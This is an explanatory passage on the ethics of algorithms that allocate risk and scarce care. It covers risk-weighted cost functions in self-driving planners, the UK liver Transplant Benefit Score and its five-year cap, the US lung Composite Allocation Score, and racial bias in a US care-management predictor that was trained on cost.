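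Geisslinger illustrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a limit, the planner overtook, because it accepted more danger the further the car fell below its target speed. With *R*max set at one in ten million, the car stayed behind the scooter, although the planner had no rule about overtaking or following distance. This result depended on looking two seconds ahead, since one second was too short to properly assess the danger of pulling out.

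A stricter limit does not always make driving safer. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) reports that lower limits can reduce risk in simulation, and the dissertation shows where this stops. Geisslinger added various limits to a standard planner that otherwise ignored risk and ran it through 2,000 simulated scenarios:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk that resulted |
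|---|---|
| No limit | 10.8 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.6 in 100,000 |

Tightening the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 made moderately risky moments rarer but very risky ones more common. A regulator who set only the limit could therefore make traffic more dangerous by tightening it.

### Four cost terms

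Many paths usually pass the check, and they divide the remaining risk differently. The planner scores each division with four terms, each based on a principle from ethics. For *n* road users, the first three are

total risk: *T* = (1/*n*) Σ *R*ᵢ

equality: *E* = the average of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all pairs of road users

worst harm: *W* = (largest *H*ᵢ)^*γ*.

*T*, the utilitarian term, is low when risk is low overall, even if one person bears nearly all of it. *E* is low when everyone's risk is similar. *W* is based on the maximin principle, which the philosopher John Rawls used in a theory of justice and which gives priority to whoever is worst off. *W* depends only on the most severe injury that could result, however unlikely. Because it leaves out probability, it would otherwise be far larger than the other terms, so the researchers shrink it with an exponent *γ* of at least 1.

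The fourth term reduces the weight of a road user who is responsible for the danger. The planner works out the area that each person could reach physically and legally, and if a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, for example because the cyclist had run a red light, it holds the cyclist responsible. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility, because their vehicles bring most of the danger into traffic. So does a driver who could have avoided a collision, such as one who runs into the car in front. Writing *r*ᵢ for a person's responsibility, from 0 up to but not including 1, the full risk cost is

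*J* = *w*₁*T* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*W* − (*w*₁/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ.

The first and last terms add up to (*w*₁/*n*) Σ (1 − *r*ᵢ)*R*ᵢ, so someone with a responsibility of 0.2 has 80 per cent of the usual weight in the total. The 2022 preprint misprints the last term by repeating *T*, which would cancel the total risk. It also omits the division by *n*, which is included in the dissertation. Without that division, in a scene with three road users, anyone with a responsibility above one third would have a negative weight, and the car could lower its cost function by putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger saw this and chose the corrected form to prevent it.

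The principles can favor different paths, as an invented example shows. A car approaches a cyclist from behind while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Path A stays in the lane and passes close to the cyclist, with a risk of 0.001 to the car, 0.010 to the cyclist and 0 to the oncoming car. The worst possible harm is 0.6. Path B swings out around the cyclist, with a risk of 0.003 to each of the three. The worst possible harm rises to 0.8 because a head-on crash would be more severe.

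| What the planner minimises | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car itself | 0.001 | 0.003 | A |
| Total risk, *T* | 0.0037 | 0.0030 | B |
| Inequality, *E* | 0.0067 | 0 | B |
| Worst harm, *W*, with *γ* = 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | A |

If responsibility is left out and the three terms each have a weight of 1, an exponent of 1 gives a sum of about 0.610 for Path A and 0.803 for Path B, so the car passes close to the cyclist. The worst-harm term alone determines this choice, because it is about a hundred times larger than the other terms. Raising the exponent *γ* shrinks it, and once *γ* passes about 22, Path B has the lower sum and the car swings out.

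The researchers said the exponent was meant to bring the worst-harm term into the same range as the others, which can require a value as high as 22. In this example, matching the term's average size to that of the total-risk term would take an exponent of about 22.5, just past the point where the choice flips. A committee that carefully debated the three weights might never hear of the exponent, because it looks like a technical parameter.

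### Weights from a survey

Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend particular weights. They wanted a social consensus to determine them, and Geisslinger later tried to measure that consensus with an online survey. The survey avoids two weaknesses of the Moral Machine because its questions don't specify people's age or status and they give a probability for every harm.

In one question, Option A gives one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other safe. Option B gives the first person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. Both options carry a total risk of 0.48. Someone who cares most about equality should pick B, while someone more concerned with avoiding the worst harm should pick A. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and nine answers leave a fairly small range of possible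 weights.

The average weights were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for worst harm and 11.7 per cent for equality, but they varied widely between people. Some mix of the three principles fully explained the answers of about 81 per cent of respondents, compared with about 7 per cent if they had clicked at random. So the principles describe reasonably well how these people think about risk. But only 247 people responded, 80 per cent of them men, and most were Germans in their twenties. Geisslinger points out that an average is a compromise, and that finding a consensus would mean asking people which settings they could accept.

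The weights also do not transfer directly to driving. The survey question compares a harm of 0.6 directly with a harm of 1.0, which works only if the exponent *γ* is 1. The planner shrinks the worst-harm term with an exponent that respondents never saw, so the effect of a 34.7 per cent weight in traffic depends on the *γ* the engineer picks.

### What shifted in 2,000 simulated scenarios

The 2022 study gave the principles equal weights and compared the resulting "ethical" planner with two others. A selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner ignored risk. In the public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, a single setting switches between the three. The 2,000 scenarios came from CommonRoad, an open collection of simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed by researchers to be dangerous.

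Most risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both lowered everyone's risk compared with the standard planner. The car's highest risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but those of pedestrians and cyclists were considerably lower under the ethical one, though still higher than those of people in vehicles because a crash injures pedestrians and cyclists more.

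The dissertation repeated the test with the survey weights and also ran each principle alone. It then added up the harm from all simulated crashes. Because *H* is a probability of serious injury, each total is roughly the expected number of serious injuries. The figures below for other vehicles are the harm to others minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | The car itself | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
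|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to the car rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, so people in other vehicles bore about two thirds of the increase. Geisslinger's description of this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car is therefore incomplete.

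The planner that minimised only total risk did almost exactly as well as the ethical one. It caused slightly less harm overall and slightly more to pedestrians and cyclists, but both differences are too small to mean much. So in these scenarios, most of the benefit came from counting everyone's risk, and also considering equality and the worst harm changed little. Equality alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but compared with minimising total risk, it prevented 0.69 of harm to them and added 5.42 to the car.

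These results come from few crashes, and the difference between the selfish and ethical planners amounts to about two serious injuries among pedestrians and cyclists. Other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so a simulated driver behind it might run into it at low speed where a real driver would brake. For the same reason, the researchers could not test the responsibility term. That term may be the hardest part to get right anyway, because a sensor cannot distinguish a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road from one who is running from an attacker.

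Computing time is a weak reason to leave ethics out of a driving system's objective. On one core of a laptop processor, assessing risk and responsibility more than doubled the computing time per path, but the ethical cost terms took only about 0.1 per cent of the extra time. Nearly all the rest went on estimating the risks, which a planner has to do even if it protects only its own vehicle.

### Whether the principles belong together

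Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose one another in certain scenarios.

The maximin principle is a clear example of a principle used out of context. Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, where it compares the life prospects of social groups, and warned against applying it to small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. The planner applies it to the worst injury that anyone could suffer in the next two seconds. The simulation suggests that this mismatch has practical effects. When the planner followed the worst-harm rule alone, it caused more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish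 planner did, although the rule is supposed to protect whoever is worst off. This is probably because the rule avoids severe but very improbable crashes by accepting milder but much likelier ones.

Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted later in 2023, does not reply to the two critics by name, but it treats conflicts between the principles as the reason for using several. A car that followed only the equality principle would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats both people equally. Taking total risk into account as well prevents that result. The dissertation also compares the paths chosen under each principle. In most scenarios an observer could hardly tell the paths apart, but in some the car's positions differ by more than 10 metres after two seconds.

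This is a fair defence of using more than one principle, but it answers only part of the objection. A weighted sum always produces an answer, which hides the cases where the principles disagree and the weights alone determine the result. Someone who thinks equality should never justify making everybody worse off would have to express that view as a constraint, not as a weight of 12 per cent.

### Whose estimate of the risk

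Geisslinger's planner assigns different harms to the cyclist and the car, but it calculates the probability of a collision only from the car's own information. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* argues that this omits an important factor, what other road users know. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may calculate with high confidence that it has enough room, while the other driver, who has not seen it, may be about to change lanes.

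The researchers therefore calculate the risk for every pair twice, once as the car would estimate it and once as the other road user would, given how well that person can predict the car. An egoistic planner minimises the car's estimate, an altruistic planner minimises the other road user's, and a collective planner minimises the average of the two. They ran these planners in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 were recordings from a US highway. Nobody yet has a good model of what other drivers expect a car to do, so the researchers set the drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels.

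Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two planners waited. When merging, the collective planner took a narrow gap if other drivers could predict its behaviour well and fell back to a larger one if they could not. It lost little time by considering others. At the T-junctions it covered about 1 per cent less distance than the egoistic planner, and at merges it covered slightly more, provided that other drivers were fairly sure what it would do.

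Each percentage is relative to that road user's own starting risk, so an assessor cannot subtract a rise of 8 per cent for the car from a fall of 22 per cent for someone else. The collective planner also has an advantage because it minimises the same quantity that the researchers used to measure total risk. Other traffic again did not react. Because the study does not report pedestrians and cyclists separately, it provides less evidence than Geisslinger's work about the most vulnerable road users. Both studies still found that a planner can make others noticeably safer while adding fairly little risk for its passengers.

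### Rules of blame

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, avoids weighing one person's risk against another's. It turns common-sense duties into exact rules, such as keeping a safe distance and not cutting in recklessly. A car that obeys them should never be to blame for a crash. For a car following another at speed *v*, the minimum distance is

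*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*.

Here *ρ* is the following car's response time, *a* the hardest it might accelerate during that time, *b* the least braking it will then apply, *u* the speed of the car in front, and *B* the hardest that car might brake. For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of one second and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*, the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, or about 57 metres.

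An assessor can check this rule without deciding on any moral weights, which is an advantage over a cost function. But the formula doesn't account for how badly a crash would hurt the person in front. Rules of this type also don't specify how to divide the risk that remains when everyone complies. If the car between the lorry and the cyclist keeps the minimum gap on both sides, it can use all the spare room to stay away from the lorry without breaking a rule.

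Geisslinger adds that such approaches tend to neglect how unpredictable traffic is, and cites early findings that a car relying on them alone might put avoiding blame ahead of avoiding crashes. Geisslinger's own responsibility term uses similar information, but it only reduces the weight of someone who breaks a rule and never removes them from the total. A developer could also combine the two approaches by using the rules of blame as constraints and a risk cost to choose among the paths that satisfy them.

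### Planners that copy human drivers

A planner that learns by imitation has neither a written division of risk nor rules of blame. In the simplest version, developers show the software recorded situations and adjust it to make the sum

Σ |planned path − recorded path|²

as small as possible. Nobody's risk appears in it. The software still ends up dividing risk, because the recorded drivers did so whenever they chose how much room to leave.

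Suppose that drivers in the recordings leave cyclists 1.5 metres when the opposite lane is empty and 0.9 metres when a lorry is coming. Software that copies them accurately will do the same, shifting risk from the car to the cyclist when the car is in danger, although no engineer chose this and no document records it. Imitation may also pass on unselfish habits. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* cites research by Krügel and Uhl (2024) in which people accepted some risk themselves to benefit others. A planner trained by imitation could pick up that habit too, but its developers would not know how strongly unless they measured it.

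Recordings also contain few near-crashes, when the division of risk matters most. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a planner that learns by trial and error and is explicitly penalized for risk to other road users as well as to the car. Because dangerous moments are rare, the software replays them more often during training. A separate path planner then converts the learned choice of speed and lane position into smooth motion.

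Unlike copying, the penalty puts everyone's risk into the training objective. But developers still have to infer from the learned planner's behaviour how it will divide risk in a given scene, whereas with Geisslinger's planner they can list the rejected paths and see the risk each would have imposed.

Crash totals don't show who bears the risk. Hölzer warns that a system with fewer crashes overall may still have shifted danger from vehicle occupants to vulnerable road users. Geisslinger suggests building a library of test scenes in which the ethical principles, including self-protection, would lead to different paths.

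The invented example from earlier could be one of those scenes. Suppose a learned planner takes Path A, close to the cyclist, and let *k* be the weight it effectively gives its own occupants' risk when everyone else's risk has a weight of 1. The total weighted risk is then 0.001*k* + 0.010 for Path A and 0.003*k* + 0.006 for Path B, so A's is lower only if *k* is greater than 2. The planner is behaving as if its occupants mattered more than twice as much as the cyclist or the people in the oncoming car. Comfort or journey time could also explain the choice, so an assessor would need scenes in which both paths are equally smooth and fast.

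## Setting an allocation score: who gets the organ or the extra care

A transplant service cannot divide a heart among patients the way a motion planner can shift some risk from one road user to several others, so whoever designs an allocation score has to decide what puts one patient ahead of another. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) review the reasons people have given for such choices and deny that "medical need" can settle them. Doctors can estimate how long a patient will live after a transplant, but deciding whether those years should outweigh another patient's more urgent danger requires a value judgement.

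### What a score has to predict

Persad and colleagues sort eight principles into four groups. Each principle requires different information about the patient.

| Group | Principle | What the software must know or predict | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | Lottery | Who is eligible | Ignores the difference between gaining 40 years and gaining 4 months |
| Equal chances | First come, first served | When the patient joined the list | Favours people with money and connections |
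| Worst-off first | Sickest first | Survival without treatment | Ignores how well the treatment will work |
| Worst-off first | Youngest first | Age | Puts infants ahead of young adults |
| Greatest benefit | Most lives saved | Who would survive only with treatment | Ignores how long people have lived |
| Greatest benefit | Most life-years | Survival with treatment minus survival without it | Ignores who gets the years |
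| Usefulness to others | Instrumental value | Future contribution, such as making vaccines | Invites abuse and demeaning inquiries |
| Usefulness to others | Reciprocity | Past contribution, such as donating an organ | Can require intrusive inquiries |

Some of this information is easy to get, such as a patient's age or the list of names for a lottery. Survival is harder to determine, and the life-years principle requires two estimates of it for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. Nobody can observe both in the same person, so statisticians estimate survival with a transplant from patients who received one, and survival without it from patients who were still waiting.

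Persad and colleagues reject outright both queues and treating the sickest first, although transplant services commonly use both. Queues favour people who hear about a treatment early and can travel to join several lists. Treating the sickest first passes over someone with a slowly worsening liver disease, who may be just as ill in a few years and find no liver then. It also gives hospitals a reason to exaggerate how ill their patients are, and some US transplant centres have misrepresented patients' conditions to get them organs.

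Persad and colleagues' own proposal, the complete lives system, combines youth, prognosis and the number of lives saved, with a lottery between roughly equal patients. Usefulness counts only in a public health emergency. Patients aged about 15 to 40 get the highest priority. Adolescents come before infants because they already have plans under way and their deaths would waste years of education and care.

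Persad and colleagues argue that giving a 25-year-old priority over a 65-year-old is not ageist, because everyone passes through every age and the 65-year-old would have had the same priority at 25. This argument holds for people who live under the rule all their lives, but someone who is already 65 when it starts gets only the disadvantage.

The complete lives system is a framework rather than an algorithm. It does not specify how many extra years of life outweigh a given difference in age, but software that ranks patients needs an exact number.

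### The UK liver score and its five-year window

The UK's scheme for donated livers is meant to follow the life-years principle. Until March 2018, the health service offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, livers from brain-dead donors now go to named adults on a national list, mostly in order of a Transplant Benefit Score.

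The score is not used to allocate every liver. Patients who would soon die without a transplant are offered livers first, in order of waiting time, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026). Livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the recipients.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models built from national registry data. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. For a given patient and a given liver,

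score = expected days alive with the liver − expected days alive without a transplant,

and both counts stop after five years. The calculation uses 28 facts about the patient and the donor, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

An invented example shows what the five-year limit does. A young patient would live 6 more years on average without a transplant and 30 with one. An older patient would live 1 year without and 8 with. Assume that each patient's death rate stays constant over time. A patient whose mean survival is *m* years then lives, on average,

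*m* × (1 − e^(−5/*m*))

of the next five years.

| | Young patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Benefit over five years | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Benefit over a whole life | 24 | 7 |

The older patient gets the liver, even though the young patient would gain more than three times as much from it. Stopping the count at five years leaves out about 25 of the young patient's 30 years but only about 4 of the older patient's 8. With these figures, the count would have to run for about 13.5 years before the young patient scored higher.

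Real patients show a similar pattern. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, cites modelling published in 2024 by Attia and others, which used the records of 1,808 people assessed by the Edinburgh transplant unit since 2002, plus some synthetic data. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures of liver disease severity did not differ. Predicted survival with a transplant was about 1,600 days out of a possible 1,826 for both groups. Without one, it was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

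Almost the whole age gap therefore comes from the waiting-list model. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85 per cent of transplant patients survive five years, so expected survival with a new liver is close to the five-year maximum for nearly everyone and barely affects the ranking. In Persad and colleagues' terms, a score designed to save the most life-years ends up close to sickest first, because it mostly measures need rather than benefit.

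The developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would understate what younger people stood to gain. The wider public heard about the issue in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had found out by accident that the score existed. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest that this is slightly overstated, since younger patients can get an offer. But many of them have to be severely ill first, while some older patients could expect one before they met the minimum criteria for joining the list.

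### Patients with liver cancer

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) brought wider attention to a separate fault in the score. If two patients were identical except that one had liver cancer, the waiting-list model predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. This lowered the patient's estimated benefit from a transplant, and so their place on the list. In the first three years of the scheme, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score.

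Narayanan and colleagues trace the probable cause to the data. The developers fitted separate equations for patients with and without cancer, and the two groups came from different sources. The cancer patients in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set of equations could look reasonable by itself, so an assessor could not find the problem by reading the coefficients. The assessor had to run a counterfactual test, putting the same patient through both sets and changing only the diagnosis. This test would have taken little effort to run before the first liver was offered.

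NHS Blood and Transplant put new estimates into the score on 4 October 2022, according to its monitoring report. In April 2025, the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked as intended.

### The case for the scheme

Supporters of the score can cite fewer deaths. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation, run before the score was introduced, that compared the old regional system with ranking by need, by outcome after transplant and by benefit. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population. Deaths among people waiting fell after 2018, and the patient organisations that criticise the score accept this. According to the website agediscrimination.info, younger patients already waited longer before the scheme began, so the score did not create the whole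 gap.

Transplant clinicians Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a reply to its critics in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, their case is that young people with liver cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That is a reason to make some of these patients wait, but it does not justify a model in which having cancer increases a patient's predicted survival.

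It is also unclear how much of the fall in deaths is due to predicting benefit. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, which would help very ill patients in regions with few livers under almost any ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list and a better measure of need together explain most of the improvement. If they are right, the health service could change how it counts benefit and keep most of the improvement.

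Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the age effect. The developers could collect longer follow-up data, add a constraint that keeps recipients' ages close to a distribution society has agreed on, or remove age from the inputs. The researchers like the last option least, because removing a sensitive input seldom fixes a badly chosen target. Longer follow-up addresses the cause most directly, but 15-year predictions would be less certain than five-year ones and would be based on patients who had their transplants under older methods of treatment.

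The patient organisations also want the score to include quality of life. A person with relentless itching may be unable to sleep or work for years yet be in little danger of dying, and a score that counts only days alive gives this suffering no weight. One former patient described planning suicide after a couple of years on the waiting list. Persad and colleagues warn that quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, disadvantage disabled people. A designer could avoid part of that problem by scoring how much a transplant would relieve a patient's symptoms, so that a permanent disability unrelated to the liver would not lower anyone's place on the list.

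A review of the scheme finished in late 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work would move into an implementation phase led by Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 critique. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the UK liver transplant list in March 2025.

*Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) proposes a benefit score for US patients with liver cancer, based on 30,565 records, and still defines benefit as the difference in survival over five years. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* favours benefit scores but notes that specialists have not reached a consensus on whether benefit should count in allocation at all.

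### A lung score with published weights

Since March 2023, patients in the United States who need a lung have had a Composite Allocation Score, a sum of up to 100 points. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the policy, publishes the weight of each factor in the score, and its board votes on changes. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the earlier weights and those in force since 7 May 2026.

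| What earns points | Maximum before | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|
| Low expected survival on the waiting list, over one year | 25 | 23.61 |
| High expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being hard to match, because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being close to the donor hospital ("placement efficiency") | 10 | 15 |

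This score turns most of Persad and colleagues' principles into points. It gives points to the sickest patients, those with the best prognosis, the young and past donors. It also gives points to hard-to-match patients, which brings their chances closer to everyone else's. The weights came partly from exercises such as OPTN (2020), in which the transplant community compared the goals in pairs. Researchers have used similar surveys for kidney allocation and self-driving cars.

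The weights do not fully determine who comes first, because a formula converts each prediction into points. If *d* is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and *D* the number in the five years after one, then

waiting-list points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

post-transplant points = 23.61 × *D* / 1,826.

The waiting-list formula rises steeply as a patient's expected survival gets short, while the post-transplant formula is linear. On the waiting list, a patient who can expect to live half the year gets 3.9 points, and one who can expect to live 73 days gets 11.9.

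Suppose the two invented liver patients needed lungs instead, with the same survival figures. The young patient would get 0.3 points for urgency and 21.7 for survival after the transplant, for a total of 22.0. The older patient would get 2.2 and 17.6, for a total of 19.8. The young patient now comes first, although the lung score also stops counting survival after five years. The UK liver score subtracts one survival figure from the other, so the older patient's short life expectancy without a transplant counts in full. The US lung score gives few points for urgency until a patient is much closer to death.

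In a public comment that OPTN published in May 2026, the directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital wrote that the weight on long-term survival already disadvantages older patients with scarred lungs. Two services that aimed to balance urgency against survival have therefore drawn complaints of unfairness, one to older patients and the other to younger ones.

### An emergency vote on distance

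OPTN's board raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 points in an emergency vote on 20 November 2025. Officials had found that more organs were going to patients out of the official order since the lung score began. The board hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the order easier to follow.

The board raised the weight from 10 points to 15 and also replaced the formula behind it. The new formula mattered more than the higher weight, just as the exponent mattered more than the weights in Geisslinger's planner. Under the old formula, two patients whose hospitals are 400 and 1,000 nautical miles from the donor received about 8.4 and 7.2 points, a difference of 1.2. Under the new one they receive 12.75 and 3.75, a difference of 9, which is nearly twice the most that anyone can earn for a hard-to-match blood type.

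Several commenters in May 2026 wrote that OPTN's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. A lung patient relayed concerns from a letter by seventeen patient organisations, including that early modelling had suggested more deaths among high-risk patients on the waiting list. An anonymous transplant physician wrote that greater public scrutiny was already reducing out-of-order allocation before the change.

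Earlier simulations by Maryam Valapour and colleagues, reported in Physician's Weekly, support the same conclusion. All six versions of the lung score they tested reduced waiting-list deaths, by between 36 and 47 per cent compared with the system then in use, and the reductions were larger when placement efficiency had a lower weight. None of this evidence shows how many people the new weights have harmed, and OPTN is collecting figures on how many patients die or become too sick while waiting, by age, blood type and diagnosis. But the evidence put the burden of proof on the board, which acted before asking for public comment.

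The score seems to have worked well before the change. *Lung transplant waitlist deaths drop under new composite allocation system* (OR Manager, 2025) reports that Columbia University researchers used the records of 24,368 patients to compare waiting-list outcomes under successive systems. Patients in the most urgent 5 per cent were three times less likely to die waiting than before 2017, according to RT Magazine. That comparison also includes the effect of ending the old local boundaries in 2017, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the score.

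Publishing the weights let patients and doctors see exactly what had changed and use numbers to argue about it, though it did not prevent a disputed decision. The emergency rule expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it following public comment.

OPTN (2021) called lungs the first organ to move to a single composite score, and Medical Xpress (2023) reported that all other organs were expected to follow. The 2025 resolution applies to every active policy with a placement-efficiency term, but it amends only the lung policy's text. US liver patients have a different system, in which a fixed formula scores how ill they are and a national board can grant a higher score when the formula understates a patient's urgency (OPTN, *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS*).

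### Predicting cost in place of need

Scores also decide who gets extra care, and the best-known failure in this area came from a commercial predictor. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and more appointments. They choose the patients with a type of software that, by industry estimates, is applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) gained rare access to one such system's inputs, predictions and objective.

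They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who could suggest enrolling them. The software did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, as a proxy for how much care they would need.

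Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. If *H* is a patient's actual health in the following year and *R* the risk score, a fair score should satisfy

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White],

where E stands for the average. It did not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

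When the researchers repeated the test with cost in place of health, the software passed. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 and care for White patients cost $4,995. An assessor who checked the predictions only against cost, which the developers had trained the software to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

Both results can be true because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get transport or time off work for appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust and to how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates Black patients' need when it is used to measure need.

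To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers swapped patients near the cut-off whenever a White patient just above it was healthier than a Black patient just below it. They stopped when the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No real software could reach the second figure, because the swaps used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which software would have to predict.

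In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same inputs by the same method, changing only the quantity to predict. The table describes the patients each predictor placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
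| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but it made the forecast of spending somewhat worse. That matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money, but hardly at all to one that runs it to help the sickest. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses, so even the improved version probably understates the needs of people with poor access to care.

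Doctors did little to correct the software. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores. That difference is well within the range of chance. A doctor with the final say may therefore be a weak safeguard if the software has already determined which patients the doctor considers.

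The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Narayanan and colleagues have since identified the same kind of fault in the liver score, which uses five-year survival as a proxy for lifetime survival. They call it a mismatch between the target, which the software predicts, and the construct, which its designers care about. Insurers that use software to predict how much care someone will need have to make the same choice of target.

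### Fixed formulas and trained predictors

The liver and lung scores are formulas that stay the same until somebody changes them, although statisticians fitted parts of them to data from past patients. The cost software, by contrast, is a trained predictor.

People disagree about whether the liver score counts as AI. Narayanan and colleagues call it AI because its developers derived it from data and it is too complex for a doctor or patient to work out in their head. A reader objected in the comments that it is an ordinary survival regression, and that the severity score it replaced was also a statistical rule. The reader has a point about the method, but a different method would not have helped. A neural network trained to predict survival over five years would also have put older patients first, and greater accuracy would only have made it do so more consistently.

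A rule can even produce an age effect without predicting anything. In the UK, when a heart came from a donor aged 16 or over, children ranked below adults on the waiting list. After pressure from doctors and families over children waiting five times longer than adults, the transplant service announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Correcting this required a change of policy rather than better data or software.

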